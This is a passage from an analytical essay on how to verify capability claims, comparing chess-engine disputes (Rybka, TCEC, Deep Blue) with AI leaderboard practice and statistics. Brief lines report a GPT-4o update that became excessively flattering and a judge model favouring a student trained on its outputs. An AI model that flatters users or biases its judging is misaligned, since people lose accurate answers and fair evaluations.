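Riis also complained that Rybka's competitors had judged the case. Williamson belonged to the team behind Hiarcs, which inherited the 2008 title, and Anthony Cozzie, whose Zappa inherited the 2007 title, had signed the complaint. Levy answered that top chess programmers were best able to judge such evidence, and there were very few of them. The ICGA had also invited Rajlich to join the panel and repeatedly asked him for a defence, but he sent only brief denials. The ICGA's accounts conflict on when the panel voted. Levy told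 ChessBase that it voted before the secretariat wrote its report, while van den Herik and colleagues put the vote after the report was complete.

Computer chess split over the verdict. ChessBase's *Feedback on the ICGA/Rybka disqualification scandal* (2012) includes a letter from the chairman of the Dutch computer chess association, which refused to apply the ban. Ed Schröder, who had signed the original complaint, asked the ICGA to delete his own two world titles from its records. (ChessBase sold Rybka, as several of its readers pointed out.)

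Rajlich and a supporter, Chris Whittington, took the matter to the ethics commission of FIDE, the international chess federation. Chess for All Ages' *The Rybka* (2015) quotes part of the ruling, in which the commission found that the lifetime ban had no clear basis in the ICGA's statutes and that Rajlich had not been given sufficient procedural guarantees. It gave the ICGA a warning and asked it to change its statutes. In the TalkChess discussion *FIDE Ethics Commission ruling on ICGA/Rybka complaint*, Hyatt took the ruling to mean that a lifetime ban would have been acceptable if the rules had mentioned it. Another member replied that FIDE had plainly found the ban itself to be a violation. Both agreed that the commission had left the application of rule 2 to the ICGA, so FIDE never decided whether Rybka derived from Fruit.

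There is strong evidence that Rybka's 2006 and 2007 entries used an evaluation function derived from Fruit's, and Rajlich did not declare the derivation. Whether he copied code or reimplemented Fruit's ideas probably cannot be settled without the original source code. The ICGA had much less evidence about Rybka's last three titles, and it imposed a penalty that its rules did not provide for.

### Derived engines at TCEC

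Neural networks made originality harder to define, because two engines can run the same code with differently trained networks. In 2018 Albert Silver, the ChessBase writer, entered DeusX in TCEC, using Leela's engine to run a network he had trained himself. In *Update from LCZero core devs team on DeusX TCEC entry*, crem (2018) wrote for Leela's developers that TCEC should not have admitted DeusX, and that Silver had not told the organisers how much of the work was the Leela developers'.

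By Season 14, TCEC required a neural-network engine to be unique in at least two of three parts: the code that trains the network, the trained network, and the engine that runs it. AllieStein met this requirement, but in *My failed attempt to change TCEC NN clone rules* (2019), a TalkChess thread, crem objected that it still used Leela's network design and the code that made the network run fast. crem estimated that about 90% of the code changes that had strengthened Leela in the past year were in those parts, so a rival got the improvements without having to develop them. Dietrich Kappe, who trained networks for chess engines, answered that researchers normally count differently trained networks as different models, and that if the design were what mattered, everyone would have to make way for AlphaZero. In the end, crem doubted that TCEC could write the boundary into its rules at all.

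*TCEC has no rules regarding engine uniqueness or data training* (Birchfield) found no uniqueness requirement in the rules for Season 20. TCEC still chose which new engines to invite, and it could remove one. According to a statement in *A Thank You, to TCEC* (Grant, 2020), TCEC expelled Houdini and Fire in December 2020 for covertly containing other engines' code, and struck them from past final standings in which they had won prizes. Stockfish's developers later sued ChessBase, which sold Houdini. Lichess' *Settlement Reached in Stockfish v ChessBase* reports that ChessBase conceded that Houdini 6 had used Stockfish in breach of its licence. This concession supports TCEC's decision on Houdini, whereas the Rybka verdict never received support of this kind.

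The Leela team withdrew from the final WCCC, in 2024, because the ICGA had admitted ShashChess, a modified Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero's *Why we withdrew from WCCC* (2024) reports that a similarity test could barely tell the two engines' evaluation functions apart. ShashChess's new features were also optional, so its operator could switch them off and play what was essentially Stockfish without anyone noticing. The ICGA called the engine "significantly different", but by the Leela team's account, the ICGA had only passed on the developers' answers and had not tested the program itself. As a competitor, the Leela team had an interest in the outcome, but its point about the settings is sound, because inspecting a program's code can't show which options were on during a game.

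### Updates during an event

TCEC's organisers can more easily verify which engine is playing, because they have the program and run it themselves. Under the Season 20 rules, nobody could update an engine once a league or final had begun. Developers of promoted engines could usually submit a new version before the next stage. Earlier rules also allowed one repair per division for an engine that kept crashing.

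An engine can change during a TCEC season, so the winner may not be the same program that entered. In Season 19, the engine Igel returned after a promotion with an entirely different way of evaluating positions, using a neural network. TCEC's rating list also pools all versions of an engine under one name, so a rating, unlike a match result, doesn't apply to a particular version.

The rule was tested in 2015, when an experimental version of Stockfish with new code for using several processors lost two of its first four games on time, one of them a single move from victory. Chess Daily News' *Press release regarding the Stockfish case in TCEC Stage 3* reproduces the organisers' decision. They ruled that losing on time was not the sort of bug that allowed a repair. They then asked the other engines' programmers whether Stockfish could go back to its previous version, and gave each a veto. All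 who answered agreed. Stockfish had to finish one round against every opponent before the change, and its losses stood.

This was generous, but it meant that Stockfish's final score in that stage combined the results of two programs. TCEC at least announced when the change would happen, so anyone could work out each program's score.

### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised its second-place ranking on LMArena, now called Arena. Visitors to the site put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Meta's announcement mentioned that the score belonged to an experimental chat version, but many readers assumed it came from the model they could download.

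Users soon noticed that the version on the site wrote long, chatty answers full of emoji, while the released one was much terser. Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced LMArena's response. The site wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." It published more than 2,000 of the model's contests for inspection and added the released version, which ranked far lower. (Meta had also tested other variants privately, which the next section covers.)

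The votes for the experimental version were real and showed that Meta could build a model that visitors liked very much, but they were poor evidence about the model Meta had released. The entrant was the only one of the claim's six parts that was wrong, but that was enough to mislead anyone choosing a model.

### Arena's current rules

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, in the version of 30 April 2026, limits the leaderboard to models that the public can use. A company may have a model listed shortly before its release if it meets several conditions:

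- It publicly commits to making the model available within two weeks of the score's publication.
- It confirms in writing that the model tested is identical to the one it intends to release.
- It gives Arena access for at least 30 days.

If the released model differs from the one tested, or the company withdraws access early, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. Arena also marks the early score as preliminary until the public version has collected enough new votes.

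These rules would have caught the Llama 4 substitution. The written confirmation would have forced Meta either to disclose the difference or to make a false statement. But the confirmation is no better a check than the WCCC's entry form, and the policy does not explain how Arena would discover a difference. The new votes are a better safeguard because they come from the version that the public gets. A substitution as large as Meta's would show up in the rating, but a small one could be mistaken for chance variation.

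### Silent updates, prompts and internal models

A company usually offers its model through an API, which lets customers' programs send requests to the company's servers. The company can replace the model on those servers without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that it had become far too flattering, and withdrew the update within days. Anyone who tested "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT during those days tested the withdrawn version.

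A model can change during Arena's 30 days of access even if it is available every day. Dated versions help evaluators tell one model from the next. Arena's policy, for example, treats gpt-4o-0513 and gpt-4o-0806 as two models, much as CCRL lists separate releases of Stockfish. If a company offers no dated version, an evaluator can ask the model the same questions every week and watch for a shift in its answers. That will reveal a big change but not a subtle one, because answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

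A model with unchanged weights can also behave differently if its system prompt changes, meaning the instructions it receives before the user's question. Arena lets companies choose the system prompt for the test, so a company could ask for warm, detailed answers there and supply no such prompt to its customers. The policy does not specify whether "identical" covers the prompt. It should, for the same reason that ShashChess's settings mattered.

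Safeguards raise a harder problem, because there may be good reasons to test a model without them. Suppose a model can turn 39% of a set of software flaws into working attacks, and its maker then adds a filter that blocks nearly all such requests. The customer's version might score close to zero, though anyone who gets around the filter can still use the underlying ability. The 39% is the right figure for judging how dangerous the model could be, while the score with the filter correctly describes the product. An evaluator can publish both if each is clearly labeled.

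Some models, such as AlphaZero, are never sold. Arena tests unreleased models under anonymous labels, but it reports the results only to the company and keeps them off the leaderboard. That rule suits a leaderboard meant to help people choose a model, but it would be a bad rule for finding out how far AI has advanced, since a company's best model may be unreleased. An internal model can be a legitimate entrant if the claim is about what AI can do rather than what customers can buy.

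It is hard to show later which internal model took the test, as it was with the Rybka of 2007. One solution is for the developer to give the evaluator a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of weights. If even one number in the file changes, the code almost certainly changes too. An auditor who later sees the file can confirm that it is the same one, and the developer doesn't have to give the evaluator the weights for this check. The hash doesn't cover the prompt, scaffold or safeguards, so the evaluator has to record those separately. It can also raise false alarms, because compressing a model to make it cheaper to run changes the hash even if the answers hardly change.

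### Does it matter who taught the model?

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is the closest AI parallel to the dispute over Fruit, although the new model's developer may never see the stronger model's code.

Chess engine developers do something very similar in the open. Leela Chess Zero's developers published their training data under a free licence, and wrote in *The importance of open data* (2021) that they were "very pleased" that Stockfish had started to use it. In its announcement of version 14, the Stockfish team credited billions of positions evaluated by Leela. By version 18, the team could train Stockfish's networks on more than 100 billion. Stockfish's win over Leela in the Season 28 final shows that an engine trained on another's data can surpass it.

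TCEC had a guideline that an engine's training data must come from its own search or evaluation. Birchfield (2021), in *TCEC has removed its NNUE Guidelines*, noted that the organisers dropped it in October 2021, about four months after Stockfish began using Leela's data. Schröder did not regret its removal, because it would have forced a beginner to write a good evaluation function by hand before training a network, which he called ridiculous.

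Where an ability came from doesn't affect whether most capability claims are true, even if acquiring it breached a licence or contract. Rybka beat its opponents in 2007 regardless of who deserved the credit for its evaluation function. Similarly, a model that solves 80% of some set of tasks is just as useful to a buyer whether or not it learned from a rival's answers.

How a model gained its ability matters when the developer makes a claim about it. If DeepMind had trained AlphaZero on Stockfish's evaluations, the wins would still have been real, but the claim that it had learned chess from the rules alone would have been false. A company may also announce that it has matched a leading model at a tenth of the training cost. If it trained its model on the leading model's answers, that figure leaves out the cost of training the leading model, which somebody else paid. The result would then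 not show that a newcomer could do the same without a stronger model to learn from.

Distillation can also make a model's score less predictive of its performance on other tasks. A model trained on a sample of another's answers may match it on similar questions but do worse on unfamiliar ones. If the teacher had memorised a benchmark, its answers could contaminate the student's training data. If the teacher is also the judge, it may favour its student, as Claude did in Bansal and Maini's experiment.

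These reasons don't require an evaluator to ban distilled models. The ICGA's 2013 rule covered data as well as code, and a similar rule for AI would have developers name the models whose outputs they trained on. It would be hard to enforce, because a similarity test can show that two models answer alike, but both may have learned from the same public web pages, many of which now contain text that other models wrote.

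## How many games a result needs and which results get published

Even if an organiser confirms each entrant's identity, equalises the hardware and chooses new openings, the same two engines will probably get a different score in a rematch, because part of any result is luck. The size of that part depends mainly on the number of games and the share of draws, and anyone can estimate it from the final score. But the estimate will be wrong if somebody played several matches and reported only the best one.

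### From wins and draws to a margin of error

If an engine has W wins and D draws in n games, its average score per game is

s = (W + D/2)/n

The variance measures how far single games fall from that average:

v = (W + D/4)/n − s²

The 95% interval then runs from s − m to s + m, where the margin is

m = 1.96 × √(v/n)

About 95% of intervals worked out this way contain the score that the engine would average over an endless match.

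In the TCEC Season 14 final, Stockfish had ten wins, 81 draws and nine losses against Leela. Its score was 0.505 per game, with a variance of (10 + 20.25)/100 − 0.505², or about 0.047. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.047/100), or 0.043, which gives an interval from 0.462 to 0.548. Stockfish's score corresponds to a lead of 3 Elo points, but the result is compatible with anything from 26 points behind to 33 ahead. Stockfish won the title under the rules, but the match is hardly any evidence that it was the stronger engine.

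| Match | Score | Margin | Elo lead | 95% interval in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCEC Season 14, Stockfish v Leela | 50.5% | 4.3 points | 3 | −26 to 33 |
| TCEC Season 29, Stockfish v Reckless | 59% | 7.6 points | 63 | 9 to 120 |
| AlphaZero v Stockfish, 2017 | 64% | 4.4 points | 100 | 68 to 134 |
| AlphaZero v Stockfish, 2018 | 57.45% | 1.2 points | 52 | 44 to 60 |

Both TCEC finals had 100 games, but the margin of error was larger in Season 29 because only 36 games in that final were drawn. A win or a loss is further from the average score than a draw is.

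The two AlphaZero intervals do not overlap, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the halving of its lead. Combining the two margins puts the real fall between about 14 and 82 Elo, assuming the games were independent. All 100 games of the first match began from the normal starting position, and if some of them followed the same moves, the margin should be wider.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so a margin ten times smaller takes 100 times as many games. To reduce Season 14's margin from 30 Elo to 3, TCEC would need 10,000 games. If each game took four hours and the engines played one game at a time, the match would last more than four years.

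Several matches together can show which engine is stronger even when a single match cannot. Chessdom lists the scores of the 12 consecutive finals that Stockfish won, from Season 18 to Season 29. Treating the games as independent, the confidence interval includes a tie in five of those finals. But if every final had been a coin toss, Stockfish would have had a 1 in 4,096 chance of winning all 12.

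### Why pairs give a narrower interval

TCEC's games are not independent, because the engines play each opening twice with colours reversed. If an opening strongly favours White and one engine wins the first game, the other will probably win the second. The formula above treats both wins as luck, although they mostly reflect the opening.

Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark* gives the result of every game in the first half of the Season 29 final, which ended with Stockfish leading Reckless by 28.5 to 21.5. Of the 25 pairs of games, Stockfish won eight, Reckless won one, and 16 were tied. In 11 of the tied pairs each engine won one game, and in the other five both games were drawn.

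If the 50 games were independent, the interval for Stockfish's lead would run from −26 to 129 Elo, which is too wide to show which engine was stronger. Treating each pair of games as a single result, with a score of 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1 point per game, and applying the same method to the 25 results gives an interval of about 13 to 87 Elo. The half-time results therefore indicate that Stockfish was probably the stronger engine. The average score is the same, but the interval is narrower because the 22 wins that cancelled each other out within pairs no longer add to the estimate of random variation.

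The interval of 9 to 120 Elo for the whole match is therefore too wide. If the pairs in the second half varied as much as those in the first, the interval should be about 37 to 90 Elo.

### Stopping when ahead

Stockfish took an early 2–0 lead in wins in the Season 14 final, and Leela evened the score. Stockfish then won three games in a row, and Leela caught up again within eight games. The score was equal after 50 games. Leela took the lead in the second half, and Stockfish overtook it near the end. An organiser free to choose when to stop the match could have declared either engine the winner.

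Stopping a match as soon as one engine has a significant lead makes false winners more likely. If two equal engines play and the organiser calculates the 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as it excludes a tie, the organiser will declare a false winner about 19% of the time, compared with 5% with a single check at the end. If the organiser checks after every game and the match has no limit, they will eventually declare a false winner. One remedy is to fix the number of games in advance, as TCEC does.

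Spectators also read too much into early scores. In the Season 29 final, which TCEC later restarted because Reckless was running slowly, Stockfish won five of the first seven pairs and Reckless won none (Matovic, Pollock and Blass, 2026, *TCEC S29 division P started*). Before the restart, Norm Pollock concluded that an update must have greatly improved Stockfish, damaged Reckless, or both. Uri Blass replied that a match with such a lead could still end in a tie, and noted that the engine Junior once led Fritz 5–0 in a match that finished 12–12.

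Blass was right about the statistics, although something was wrong with Reckless. Stockfish won eight of the first 25 pairs after the restart, or 32%. At that rate it would win at least five of seven pairs about 4% of the time, which is unusual but not extraordinary. The measured loss of speed was much better evidence of a fault than the score.

A restart also discards results, so the reason for it should not depend on who is winning. Speed meets that condition as long as the organiser would have restarted the match just as readily with Reckless ahead.

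### How Stockfish's developers test a change

Stockfish's developers need to detect gains far smaller than any TCEC final could reveal. Volunteers lend them computers through a system called Fishtest, which plays the engine with a proposed change against the engine without it. Fishtest uses a sequential probability ratio test, a method that allows testing to stop at any time.

The developer first states two hypotheses about the change. Under H0 it gains little or nothing, and under H1 it gains a specified amount. As results come in, Fishtest updates the log-likelihood ratio:

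LLR = ln(probability of the results under H1 / probability of the results under H0)

Good results raise the LLR and bad ones lower it. A guide for engine programmers, *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, gives the usual stopping bounds as −2.94 and 2.94. These correspond to a 5% risk of error in each direction, since ln(0.95/0.05) is 2.94. The change passes if the LLR reaches the upper bound, where the results are 19 times as likely under H1 as under H0, and fails if it reaches the lower bound. Until then, the games continue. The test ends quickly for a very good or very bad change, but it can take a long time for one whose effect lies between the two hypotheses.

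Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* explains that Fishtest scores games in pairs, with five possible outcomes from two losses to two wins, which substantially reduces the testing needed. Fishtest states its hypotheses in "normalized Elo", which adjusts a lead for how much the scores vary. The expected length of a test therefore depends only on the two hypotheses, not on the opening book or the share of draws. Fishtest also checks for volunteers' machines whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

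A change from May 2025, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250513-1847* (2025), had to pass two such tests:

| | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| H0, in normalized Elo | 0 | 0.5 |
| H1, in normalized Elo | 2 | 2.5 |
| Games played | 31,648 | 177,720 |
| Wins, draws, losses | 8,358, 15,240, 8,050 | 45,524, 87,276, 44,920 |
| Final LLR | 2.97 | 2.95 |

The score in the long games corresponds to a gain of only 1.2 ordinary Elo. The margin of error is roughly 0.8 Elo when calculated from pairs of games and 1.15 Elo when each game is treated as independent. Without pairs, Fishtest would have needed more than twice as many games for the same precision.

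Developers try many changes, so some useless ones will pass by luck. A change that does nothing has about a 5% chance of passing the first test and a smaller chance of passing the second, which uses new games, so it should pass both less than once in 400 tries. The gains measured in successful tests are still likely to be too high on average, because a change is more likely to pass when chance has inflated its score. As a separate check, Next Chess Move plays 20,000 games between each new development version and an old release.

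Fishtest can also test whether a change does no harm. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1755* (2025) records a code simplification that passed with an H0 of −1.75 and an H1 of 0.25. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company that replaces a model with a cheaper version and reports no significant difference. A small test can produce that result even if the cheaper version is much less capable. The company has to show that any loss is smaller than a stated amount, which usually takes more questions.

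### The margin on a benchmark

For questions that are either right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a simpler version of the same calculation. If a model solves a share p of n questions, the margin is

m = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model solves 80% of 300 questions, its score has a margin of error of 4.5 points, so the interval runs from 75.5% to 84.5%. With 500 questions, the margin is 3.5 points.

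Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unwritten set. The interval therefore estimates how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. It would not apply if a company claimed only that its model had solved 240 particular problems, but most announcements imply a broader ability.

The formula is unreliable for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known answers and found that on 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which handles small samples better. For example, GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of 50 theoretical physics questions correctly. The usual formula gives a range from 94% to an impossible 102%, while the Wilson interval runs from 90% to 99.6%. If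 Astra had answered all 50 correctly, the usual formula would have given a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval would have run from 93% to 100%.

Related questions widen the margin of error. Some reading tests ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong. For one such test, DROP, Miller found that the correct margin was about three times the naive one, which treats the questions as independent. Game pairs have the opposite effect, because an opening that helps an engine in one game hurts it in the next and the luck cancels.

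Asking a model the same questions again removes only part of the luck in its score. Averaging several runs reduces the variation in its answers from one run to the next, but doesn't correct for questions that happened to suit the model. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third, and unlimited runs would cut it by only two-thirds.

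When another AI model marks the answers, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions add uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors that ignored these choices were 53 to 70% too small in the cases studied.

An evaluator can gain precision by comparing two models question by question. Suppose model A solves 80% of 500 tasks and model B solves 77%. If the models were tested on separate sets of 500 tasks, the margin of error on the 3-point gap would be 5.1 points, too wide to tell which model is better. Suppose instead that both were tested on the same 500 tasks, and that A alone solved 30 of them and B alone solved 15. The models had the same result on the other 455, and the margin falls to 2.6 points, so A is probably better. Reducing the margin to one point at the same rate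 of disagreement would take about 3,500 tasks. Most benchmarks of difficult work are smaller than that, so they often can't separate the leading models.

### One attempt, five attempts or a vote

A margin of error doesn't make two companies' scores comparable if they count attempts differently. A single-attempt score is the share of questions a model gets right on one try. A best-of-k score counts a question as solved if any of k tries is right. With a majority vote, the model answers k times and submits its most common answer.

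The table compares them for five tries, assuming that all wrong tries on a question give the same wrong answer.

| Chance of being right on one try | Best of five | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 99% | 68% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |

The best-of-five score is higher in both cases. Voting raises the score only if the right answer is the more common one, and lowers it if the model usually makes the same mistake. When the wrong answers are scattered, voting does better than the table suggests, because a right answer that appears on only 30% of tries may still be the most common.

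A customer can use a majority vote because it needs no answer key. A best-of-k score describes a usable system only if something other than the key picks out the right answer. In the test on Erdős problems, for example, a proof checker can reject any number of failed proofs.

### The best of ten equal variants

Best-of-k scoring takes the best attempt at each question, while selective reporting takes the best of several whole tests, which can raise the published score even if all the versions tested are identical.

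If a developer tests ten copies of a model that would solve 60% of all questions of some kind, each on its own random set of 300, one copy may score 57% and another 62% by luck. If the developer repeats this many times and publishes only the best of the ten scores each time, the published scores will average about 64.4%. On new questions, the top-scoring copy would average 60%.

| Equal variants tested | Average excess, separate questions | Average excess, shared questions |
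|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 4.4 points | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 5.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 6.4 points | 4.5 points |

The last column assumes that all the variants answer the same 300 questions and that their scores have a correlation of 0.5. An easy set of questions then raises every score, so one variant is less likely to stand out by luck.

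Picking the top score from many entries inflates it, even when no results are hidden. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined 173 entries on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and compared the winner's score on that sample with its score on the full test. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they estimated that the top score of 79.2% was about 0.9 percentage points too high. They also identified a leading group of 13 models whose order the test could not determine.

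The top score on that leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. A gain of half a point is too small to be good evidence of a better model, but those seven records may still reflect real improvements, because luck had probably inflated the previous records too.

An outsider doesn't know how many unpublished variants there were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore ask how many hidden variants a published lead could survive. They adapt the "file-drawer" calculation from other sciences, which asks how many unpublished studies it would take to overturn a finding. The answer depends on how alike the variants are. In their examples, 27 related variants require the same caution as 5 to 19 independent ones.

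Yang and Chen then checked 394 claims on the Open LLM Leaderboard that a model was better than the one ranked just below it. For 391 of them, the lead was too small to support the claim even if the developer had tested only one variant. Neighbours on a list of nearly 400 models are bound to be close, so this finding doesn't imply that the first model is no better than the hundredth. One of the other three claims would also be unsupported if the developer had tested three or more variants.

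### The Leaderboard Illusion

The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. More than half of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the site, and they disclosed this.

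To find unreleased models, the researchers collected contests from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate image leaderboard. They attributed ten to Google and none to academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about its maker. Companies could see how their variants scored and choose which to release, and Arena did not publish the scores of the others.

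The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, as LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out. But the gap also supports the researchers' argument, because luck alone moved a model several places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a gap that is harder to explain by luck.

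Singh and colleagues disagreed with LMArena most about how much a company could gain by testing many variants. They simulated the gain, but their summary gives about 100 points from ten variants, while their main text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It estimated a gain of about 11 Elo after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, falling towards zero as new votes came in.

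LMArena's figure is plausible for variants of equal quality. With 3,000 votes per variant and no ties, luck typically moves a rating by about 6 Elo, and the highest-rated of 50 equal variants would be rated about 14 points too high. Ties would reduce that a little. With only 1,000 votes per variant, the minimum before Arena lists a model, the highest-rated of 27 equal variants would be about 22 points too high.

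If the variants really differ, some of the winner's lead is real and new votes won't remove it. LMArena considers this a benefit, because its site helps companies find their best models. That is fair if the winner is better in general, but the company may only have found the variant that best suits the site's voters, as Meta did with the chatty version of Llama 4. More votes from the same kind of visitor won't show which of these happened.

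Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with published weights had received about 30% between them. To see what such data might be worth, the researchers trained three versions of a model with different shares of it and had GPT-4o compare their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model:

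| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions from the site's users, and MMLU is a general knowledge test. The win rate on ArenaHard rose by 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score did not improve. LMArena correctly replied that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on Arena itself. Nobody has shown how much any company gained there. The experiment is still good evidence that a developer can train a model for the kind of question Arena's visitors ask without making it more knowledgeable.

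LMArena denied that it had favoured large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. Cohere itself had tested nine in early 2025. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit how many variants a provider could test at a time, for example to three.

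Arena adopted neither proposal in its April 2026 policy. A company can still test several anonymous variants and withdraw any of them during the test. But once Arena starts testing a public model, it will not stop the test and always publishes the score. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models, which addresses another of the paper's complaints.

The policy does not specify whether votes cast before a model's release still count once its score is no longer preliminary. If Arena adds 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones that were 11 Elo too favourable, the combined score will still be about 5 or 6 Elo too high. Using only the new votes would remove the bias from luck but widen the margin of error.

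### Registering a test in advance

Medical researchers have a partial remedy for missing results. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers entered it in a public register before enrolling the first patient. The entry states the main outcome and the planned number of patients. Readers can then notice if the results never appear or if the published paper emphasises a different outcome. Some registered trials still never report their results.

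Fishtest works much like a register. A developer sets the hypotheses before the games begin, and failed tests stay on the public website along with the successful ones, so anyone can count how many ideas failed for each one that passed.

Registration would be easier to evade with AI benchmarks than with drug trials. A drug company can hardly hide a trial on a thousand patients, but an AI company that has the questions can run a benchmark overnight and register the test after seeing the score. Registration therefore works best when somebody else holds the questions and the developer can't take the test without leaving a record.

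A developer should be free to try ten variants and keep the best, which is a normal part of building a model. The score is misleading only if the same questions are used both to select the winner and to measure it. Xu and colleagues showed this by picking the top model on one half of a benchmark's tasks and testing it on the other half. Across benchmarks, the original score was 2.4 points too high on average. A developer can use one set of questions to choose a variant and leave the final measurement to an evaluator who uses a different set.

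Arena could publish much of the missing information without new testing, because it already knows how many variants each company has submitted. It could print that number beside a model's score without revealing what the other variants were. Readers could then use Yang and Chen's method with a real count instead of a guess, though they would still have to assume how similar the variants were.

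## Human help and human opponents

Even a complete list of a developer's runs would not show what people did during them. The autonomy part of a capability claim depends on who chose the problem, steered the work, selected the output and repaired it. A system may do one of these alone and need people for another. For example, a person might choose a problem and then leave the system to work on it for a week, or let the system choose its own problem and quietly correct the answer afterwards.

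### What an operator may do

Under rule 6 of the ICGA's 2010 rules for the WCCC, an operator could only relay moves, give the computer the clock times when it requested them, and synchronise its clock with the official one. Anything else needed the tournament director's approval. An operator could not even query a silent program to see whether it was still running.

If an operator typed a wrong move, the director stopped both clocks and took the game back to the error. Both teams could then adjust their programs' settings with permission, which was rarely allowed during a game. The operator was usually one of the program's developers, because the ICGA doubled the entry fee for teams that sent no developer. Enforcing the restriction on mid-game changes therefore relied on the opponent, who could see the screen and had good reason to watch it.

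An operator could also change a result by not claiming a draw. At the 2003 championship in Graz, Jonny's screen showed that its position against Shredder had occurred three times, which entitled it to a draw, but its operator played on. Shredder won the game and later won the title after a play-off.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the sixth. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) counts it as his third match against the project. He had easily beaten an earlier machine in 1989 and Deep Blue in 1996.

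The suspicion arose from game 2, when Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet move that left Kasparov with no active play. The choice looked to Kasparov like a human decision. He later resigned in a position he might have drawn, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. He could not understand how a machine that played so well had missed the draw.

When reporters asked Kasparov whether he was accusing IBM of cheating, he spoke of things "well beyond my understanding," according to a news report from the match, *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*. Chung-Jen Tan, who led the Deep Blue team, said nobody had helped the computer during the games. Kasparov asked for the machine's logs, and IBM agreed to place a copy with a neutral party. But IBM released the detailed logs only after retiring Deep Blue, and refused a rematch, according to The Conversation's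 *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*.

The published logs fit IBM's account. Before the disputed stage of game 2, the machine had ranked the queen move that would have won pawns highest. As it searched deeper, the value of that move fell and it switched to another, which is normal for a search program. The logs would be much stronger evidence if someone outside IBM had held them from the start, since a reader can't tell an untouched log from a carefully edited one.

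A neutral organiser could have settled most of this dispute at the time. An observer could have sat beside the machine and copied the log after every move. After the game, the organiser could have given Deep Blue the disputed positions again. A machine with many processors doesn't always choose the same move twice, so one different move would have proved nothing. But if it had chosen the same moves several times out of ten, there would have been little reason to suspect that a grandmaster had chosen them during the game.

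The help the rules allowed probably mattered more. IBM's team could change the program between games. *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, an article on Chess.com, mentions a reported bug at move 44 of the first game. *Man vs Machine*, on Kasparov's website, describes his opponent as the computer together with the programmers and chess experts who altered it between games. In game 6, Kasparov played a pawn move that invites White to sacrifice a knight, assuming the sacrifice was not in Deep Blue's opening book. Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster on IBM's team, told the magazine *New in Chess* in 2009 that the team had added it that morning.

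No rule forbade this, but it means that people chose the strongest move of the deciding game and that the entrant changed slightly between game 1 and game 6. TCEC's ban on updates during a final would have prevented it.

IBM's *Deep Blue* describes the 1997 match against Kasparov as the first that a computer system had won against a reigning champion at normal tournament time limits. That is true if "system" includes the team, as it did at the WCCC. It is much less certain that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Its score of 58% has a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 86% by the formula for a match score, and even that range is rough because there were only six games. A rematch would have been better evidence of which player was stronger than any log of the machine's calculations.

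### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

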